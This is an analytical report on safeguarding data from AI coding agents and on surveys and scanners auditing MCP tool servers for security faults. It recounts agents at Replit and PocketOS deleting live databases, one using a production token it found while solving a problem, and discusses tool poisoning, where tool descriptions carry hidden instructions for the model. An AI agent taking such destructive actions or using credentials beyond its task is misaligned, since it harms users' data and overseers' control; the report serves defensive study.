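Claude Code's users reject 39 percent of the plans it presents but only 3 percent of individual permission requests. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026) cites data showing that experienced users turn on automatic approval more often but also interrupt the agent more often. These findings suggest that people pay attention when asked about the direction of the work, and that a confirmation is more useful when it is rare.

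A confirmation prompt also has to make the consequences clear. In the PocketOS case, the request identified the volume only by a string of letters and digits, so a prompt displaying the request would not have revealed that the volume held live data. *Let the Agent Do It?* proposes that prompts show whether an action can be undone and ask for extra confirmation if it can't. Crane wants users to type the volume's name or approve the deletion by text message or email. These checks work only if the agent can't complete them on the user's behalf.

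Anthropic's alternative is a second model that checks each action. It blocked 937 of the 1,053 dangerous commands in the test, or 89 percent, and was no less effective in long sessions. Anthropic still recommends that a person review high-stakes changes to production systems.

### Repairs that don't depend on attention

Four repairs can protect data even if the model ignores its instructions and the user approves everything.

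| Repair | Replit | PocketOS | What people still have to do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate development and production | Would have protected the live data | Already had a staging environment, but the token also worked in production | Keep the credentials separate too |
| A credential that can't delete | Would have blocked the deletion | Would have blocked the deletion | Choose the permissions in advance |
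| Delayed deletion | Would have helped only if it covered changes inside the database | Would have kept the data recoverable | Notice before the delay ends |
| Backups beyond the credential's reach | Would have allowed a restore, as the rollback did | Would have allowed a quick restore if PocketOS had controlled them | Restore the data |

A test copy of a database or a separate environment helps only if the agent's credentials can't reach production. The agent's machine should therefore hold no production tokens, even in old files or settings, because the agent may find one while trying to solve a problem, as happened at PocketOS.

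A credential that can't delete data must also be unable to overwrite it, because an agent can destroy every customer's address without deleting a row by replacing each one with a blank. Among the 207 reports whose effects Zhong and colleagues analysed, 44 percent involved overwriting or other writes, and 39 percent involved deletion. For many tasks, the credential can be read-only. If the agent has to make changes, the owner can limit it to adding new records or to editing the few fields the task involves.

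Delayed deletion, also called soft deletion, hides data immediately but keeps it for a set period. If that period is 48 hours, data deleted at 6 p.m. on a Friday is permanently gone by 6 p.m. on Sunday, before most offices reopen. Replit keeps a removed production database for seven days, which covers a weekend. The delay uses some storage, and it means a company keeps personal data for longer after someone has asked for it to be erased. It doesn't protect the data if the credential used to delete it can also cancel the delay.

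A delay on deleting a whole database may not apply to deleting the rows inside it, so an agent that empties every table may leave nothing to restore. One solution is to hold all of an agent's changes in a temporary layer until the user accepts them. Zhong and colleagues built a file system that does this and tested it on 11 tasks with hidden destructive side effects. The agents noticed and reversed the damage in 8 tasks. In the other 3, the original files were still intact, and the user could reject the changes. This approach still relies on the user's attention, but for one review at the end instead of hundreds of approval prompts.

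Backups are the last resort, so they must be stored where the agent's credential can't delete them, such as under a separate account, preferably with another company. The older the latest backup, the more data is lost. A business with nightly backups loses at most about a day's bookings, while PocketOS initially faced losing three months' worth. Owners also need to practise restoring backups, because Lemkin didn't know that the rollback worked, and Crane didn't know that Railway had another copy, until after the data was deleted.

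## How common the faults are and how well audits find them

The deletions at Replit and PocketOS made the news because they were dramatic, so they don't show how often such faults occur. Researchers have scanned the code of thousands of public tool servers, and their estimates of the share with a serious fault range from under 3 percent to 11 percent, depending on which servers and faults they counted. Overly broad database permissions seem to be much more common.

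Code surveys also cover servers that run only on their users' own machines, which internet scans can't reach. Padilla thinks these servers may be the majority.

### Four surveys of published code

In the summer of 2025, Li and Gao collected 67,057 listings from six *registries*, the directories where people find MCP servers (*A First Look at the Security Issues in the Model Context Protocol*, 2025). Their program searched the code for risky operations, such as running text as a program, and flagged 833 servers that had one inside a tool.

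The rate is 2.7 percent, or 833 of the 31,058 servers from which the team's program extracted tools. Dividing 833 by 67,057 gives 1.2 percent, which is too low because the team scanned code from only four of the registries and did not extract tools from every server listed there. Some listings led to the same code, so the 2.7 percent figure may count some servers twice.

Oliveira and Fiser, in *Hunt Them All*, used language models to search about 19,000 code repositories for the security company TrendAI. A model first reported 17,558 faults. They then told the same model to remove hallucinations and unproven cases, which left just over 15,000. They gave a random sample of 2,287 of these to a different model, which kept 438. When they checked those by hand, they found that only 93 were exploitable, or 4.1 percent of the sample.

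From this they estimated that 600 to 1,650 repositories, or 3.1 to 8.6 percent, contain an exploitable fault. The calculation is flawed because they multiplied the number of repositories by 4.1 percent, which is a share of reported faults. Applied to the 15,000 reports, it gives about 610 faults, which would be in fewer repositories because one repository can have several. The number could be higher, because the model that cut the sample to 438 may have discarded genuine faults, and nobody checked the ones it rejected.

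*Agent Smith in Action* (Zha, Li and colleagues, 2026) analysed 10,121 servers with 90,200 tools, using a program that produced 27,123 reports. The largest class, with 9,111 reports, was broken access control, such as tools that can open too many files. Injection, where input runs as a command or query, had 8,669. Nearly a third of all reports involved several tools used in sequence, which a scanner that checks each tool separately would miss.

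The 27,123 reports are unconfirmed, and one server can have many, so they don't measure the share of servers that are faulty. The team tested 150 reports from 100 servers by running the code on an isolated machine, and reproduced the predicted effect in 124 cases, or 83 percent. Some of the other 26 may also be real, because the team lacked a login or another service that the test needed. The 83 percent may not hold for the full collection, which had 2.7 reports per server, compared with 1.5 in the sample.

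The newest registry data comes from *Same Name, Different Server* (Kraishan, 2026), a census of MCP's official registry in August 2026. Kraishan obtained the code of 14,353 of the 21,643 servers and searched it for patterns in eight classes of fault. At least one high-severity pattern appeared in 11.1 percent of the servers searched. Kraishan then checked 294 findings by hand and used the share that were correct in each class to adjust the figure, which fell to about 7.6 percent.

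| Survey | What it counted | Result | How the researchers checked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Li and Gao | Servers with a risky operation inside a tool | 2.7% of 31,058 servers | Read the code of 41 flagged servers and agreed with 37 |
| Oliveira and Fiser | Exploitable faults, leaving out missing logins | 3.1–8.6% of repositories, by their estimate | Reviewed 438 reports by hand and confirmed 93 |
| Zha and colleagues | Reports of faults | 27,123 reports from 10,121 servers | Ran the code for 150 reports and confirmed 124 |
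| Kraishan | Servers with a high-severity pattern, including missing logins | 11.1% of 14,353 servers, or about 7.6% after correction | Judged 294 findings by hand |

### Why the rates differ

Registries contain many dead links, duplicates and empty projects. Zha and colleagues discarded 7,851 of their 17,972 initial candidates, or 44 percent, because the link was dead, the project had no working server or tools, or the entry was a duplicate. Including empty projects in a survey's total lowers the reported fault rate, because they contain no code for a scanner to check.

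Even a clean list of servers is a poor guide to how many people are at risk. In Kraishan's census, the median server had one star, the mark GitHub users give to projects they like. A rate per server gives an experiment with no users the same weight as Anthropic's archived Postgres server, which people download tens of thousands of times a week. Popular servers are only somewhat safer. High-severity patterns appeared in 7.5 percent of the most popular tenth and peaked at 18.6 percent in the second-least popular tenth, but the rate didn't fall steadily as popularity rose.

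The definition of a fault has an even larger effect, and the two surveys counted largely different faults. Most of Kraishan's high-severity findings concern missing logins and related settings, such as listening on every network interface. Without that class, the corrected rate drops from about 7.6 percent to about 0.7 percent. Oliveira and Fiser left out missing logins because so many MCP servers have no login that they didn't consider it a vulnerability. SQL injection and path traversal (getting a tool to open files outside its intended folder) made up 45 percent of their confirmed faults, but Kraishan's eight classes include neither by name.

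Similar percentages can be just as misleading. VirusTotal's *What 17,845 GitHub Repos Taught Us About Malicious MCP Servers* (2025) reported that an automated audit flagged nearly 8 percent of servers. That is close to Kraishan's corrected figure, but VirusTotal was looking for servers that someone might have built to do harm. It acknowledged that developers can publish dangerous code without bad intentions.

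Surveys also disagree about *tool poisoning*, in which a tool's description contains hidden instructions for the model. *Model Context Protocol Threat Modeling and Analyzing Vulnerabilities to Prompt Injection* (2026) cites a study by Hasan and colleagues that found it in 5.5 percent of 1,899 servers. Kraishan found none in 14,353. Kraishan's patterns would miss disguised instructions, but blatant ones seem to be rare in the official registry. Li and Gao flagged 18 servers for suspicious descriptions, but most were demonstrations.

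Command injection, path traversal and remote code execution (running an attacker's program on the server) make up 66.7 percent of the published vulnerabilities in the dataset behind *Tracing MCP Security Vulnerabilities* (2026). But Kraishan's corrected rate for command injection is only 0.18 percent of servers. One likely reason for the difference is that researchers formally report coding flaws in products people use but seldom report a missing login on a hobby project.

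The last major difference is how researchers confirm a finding. Li and Gao's program uses rules from Semgrep, a general-purpose code scanner, and they judged that it had correctly flagged 90 percent of the servers they checked. When Zha and colleagues ran Semgrep by itself on their 100 servers, they could reproduce only 27 of its 141 reports, or 19 percent. Part of this gap is probably because Li and Gao kept only findings inside a tool. But reading code is also a weaker check than running it, because a reader may see input reach a dangerous operation without noticing that another part of the program makes the fault harmless.

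More than half of the 438 reports that Oliveira and Fiser reviewed did not account for the context of the code. For example, the model reported that SQL injection could let a caller change a database, even though the server already allowed callers to change it.

Filtering out false alarms also removes real faults. Zha and colleagues' program produced 150 reports with its filters on and 519 with them off. The larger set included 44 more confirmed faults, but finding them meant checking 369 more reports, or about eight for each extra fault. A scanner from Tencent found 43 confirmed faults that the filtered program had missed, although the team could confirm only 37 percent of the scanner's reports. Even a well-checked count of faults is therefore probably too low.

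### A closer look at mcp-sec-audit

A company deciding whether to install a server needs an assessment of that particular server, which a survey can't provide. Scanners such as mcp-sec-audit are meant to help. *Auditing MCP Servers for Over-Privileged Tool Capabilities* (Huang, Huang and Milani Fard, 2026) describes the two ways mcp-sec-audit checks a server.

*Static analysis* searches the code and tool descriptions for words and patterns linked to risky capabilities, such as writing files or running commands. *Dynamic analysis* runs the server in an isolated container, sends test inputs to its tools, and records which files the server opens, which programs it starts and which network connections it makes. Each method then adds up the capabilities it detected, weighted by risk and confidence, to give a score out of 100.

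The team tested both methods on nine servers that contain deliberate faults for teaching purposes. Static analysis flagged both Python servers but none of the seven JavaScript ones, because mcp-sec-audit can't yet analyse JavaScript. It still gave those seven servers a score of 0.0, which a user could mistake for a clean result. It also can't analyse TypeScript, which appears in 57 percent of the servers that Zha and colleagues collected.

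Dynamic analysis doesn't depend on the programming language, and it flagged all nine servers. That result means little, as the scores of the seven JavaScript servers show.

| Deliberate fault in the JavaScript server | Score when run |
|---|---|
| Running malicious code | 65.3 |
| Exposing secrets and personal details | 62.3 |
| Planted instructions, first server | 60.7 |
| Planted instructions, second server | 60.7 |
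| Malicious tools | 60.7 |
| A name that imitates another server's | 60.7 |
| Outdated packages | 60.7 |

Five servers received exactly the same score, even though their faults included a misleading name and an outdated package, which are unrelated and need different repairs. The most likely explanation is that the scanner detected the same capabilities in all five, perhaps ones that many JavaScript servers use when they start. It could not have detected the misleading name by watching the server run, because a name isn't part of a program's behavior, so it flagged that server without finding the actual fault.

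Huang and colleagues didn't test any harmless servers, so we can't tell how often the scanner raises a false alarm. If it also gave an ordinary weather server a score of 60.7, its flags on all nine servers would be useless as warnings.

False alarms are a concern because risky capabilities are normal in tool servers. *We Urgently Need Privilege Management in MCP* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2025) examined 2,562 MCP applications and found that 1,438 used network functions and 1,237 used system functions. A scanner that treated either capability as a fault would flag at least half of them. *VIPER-MCP* (2026) reports that the scanner MCPSafetyScanner often mistook ordinary file access for a sign of compromise. VIPER-MCP itself confirms faults by running the server. It raised no false alarms on harmless servers, but it missed kinds of fault it had no model for, including SQL injection.

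Huang and colleagues suggest that a company could automatically block new code that mcp-sec-audit rates as critical. This rule would have let through all nine deliberately faulty servers, because neither method rated any of them critical.

The paper also gives two detection rates for a single test of the scanner on 491 samples from MCPTox, a benchmark of poisoned tools. The scanner flagged 367 samples, or 74.7 percent. The second rate, 100 percent, excludes the other 124 samples because they had no explicit sign of the capabilities that the scanner's rules describe.

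The higher rate is almost true by definition, because it covers only samples that contain what the scanner looks for. The lower rate is the better guide to how many poisoned tools would get past the scanner, which is about one in four. Even the attacks it detected might not have alarmed a user, since the scanner rated 92.3 percent of the results low risk and the rest medium.

### What a scanner can't read in the code

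Scanners work best when a fault is visible in one place. Kraishan checked findings by hand, and 93 percent were correct for packages listed without a fixed version, which a scanner can detect from a single line. The figure was 71 percent for missing logins and related settings, 24 percent for over-broad scope, and 17 percent for command injection. Identifying the last two requires knowing what the rest of the program does and what the tool is for.

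The best evidence on over-broad credentials comes from *MAP* (Ma, Dai and colleagues, 2026), which compared the setup instructions of 254 database servers with their code. It sorted permissions into three levels: reading, writing and administration. For 207 servers (81.5 percent), the instructions specified a higher level than the code appeared to need. Of the 47 servers whose instructions specified a superuser or every privilege, 31 only read and added rows. *MAP* also found database credentials written into the files of 46 servers, not counting placeholders.

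The 81.5 percent describes what instructions recommend, and a careful owner may issue a narrower credential. The figure may also be too high for servers with a generic query tool, because the researchers could not count SQL that arrives only while the server is running. It is too low in another respect, because the comparison puts a role that can read every table at the same level as one that can read a single table. It would therefore have missed the excess read access in the Supabase demonstration if the server's code only read data.

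Similar gaps exist for the other anti-patterns.

| Anti-pattern | What a scanner can find | What it can't find |
|---|---|---|
| A tool that runs any query | A parameter that accepts SQL | The database role the owner will give it |
| A read-only mode that callers can escape | A known flaw in the check | Every way around the check |
| A server without a login | No login check, or a setting that turns it off | A firewall or hosting company that keeps strangers out |
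| Responses that return too much | Code that logs or returns a password | Which fields the task needs |
| A credential of unclear scope | The permissions in the setup instructions | The permissions of the real credential |
| Deletion without confirmation | A delete command with no confirmation step | Whether the host asks the user, and whether backups exist |

Most of the missing facts are decisions made by the person who installs the server. Ma and colleagues built a program that enforces one of these decisions. The owner sets the highest level of database command each server may use, and the program blocks any command above that level, even if the credential allows it. In tests, this reduced the number of queries the database could handle by 13.6 percent. The program protects an owner who has issued too broad a credential, but somebody still has to know what the server is for in order to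 set the level.

An audit also becomes outdated when the server changes. Kraishan compared successive versions of 8,900 servers and found that 51 percent had changed their description, packages or web address. Among those, the median time to the first change was less than a day. The registry keeps no record of the tools, so a developer could add a delete command to an approved server and the registry would not show it. Kraishan also found that 370 servers had moved to a different host under the same name. Most of these moves were probably routine, but a user's agent cannot distinguish a routine move from a takeover.

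### What OWASP asks of developers

Developers who want to avoid these faults have had a detailed checklist since 16 February 2026, the date of OWASP's *A Practical Guide for Secure MCP Server Development* (2026). According to Bastion's *OWASP MCP Security Guide*, a summary by a company that sells security compliance services, its recommendations include:

- an OAuth login for every remote server, with tokens that expire within minutes
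- no token passthrough
- local web servers that accept connections only from the same machine
- responses with only the fields the model needs, and errors without internal details
- a person's approval for high-risk actions
- credentials kept in a vault, a program designed to store secrets, and out of the model's reach
- a formal review before anyone adds or changes a tool

Developers can't easily follow all of the guide. It calls for signing each tool's description cryptographically so that users can detect changes, but MCP has no built-in way to do this. It also says developers should never keep secrets in environment variables, while the MCP standard says local servers should take their credentials from the environment. Bastion found that 48 percent of popular servers recommend storing credentials in environment variables or plain-text settings files. Some of their developers may have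 been following the standard.

Bastion also points out that the guide assumes its readers control the server's code. Most organisations use servers they didn't write, so they can review a server and restrict its credential but can't easily fix its code.

Nobody seems to have measured whether developers changed their servers because of the OWASP guide. The nearest evidence is how many servers meet its recommendations. The guide calls for OAuth on every remote server, but fewer than a third of those that Zhou and colleagues counted used it. Their paper came out three months after the guide, so some of the data may predate it.

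Six months after the guide, missing logins and related settings were still the most common high-severity finding in Kraishan's census. Half of the repositories had been updated within the previous 16 days, which means many owners were still working on their code and could have fixed the problem if they had known about it.

Defaults seem to have more effect than advice, as Sohail's comparison of Smithery with other hosts suggested. *Tracing MCP Security Vulnerabilities* recommends that the MCP standard deny tools permission by default. Kraishan, like Padilla, wants the software kits to require a login by default, and also wants new servers to accept connections only from their own machine unless the developer changes the setting. With these defaults, even developers who had never heard of OWASP's guide would follow two of its recommendations.
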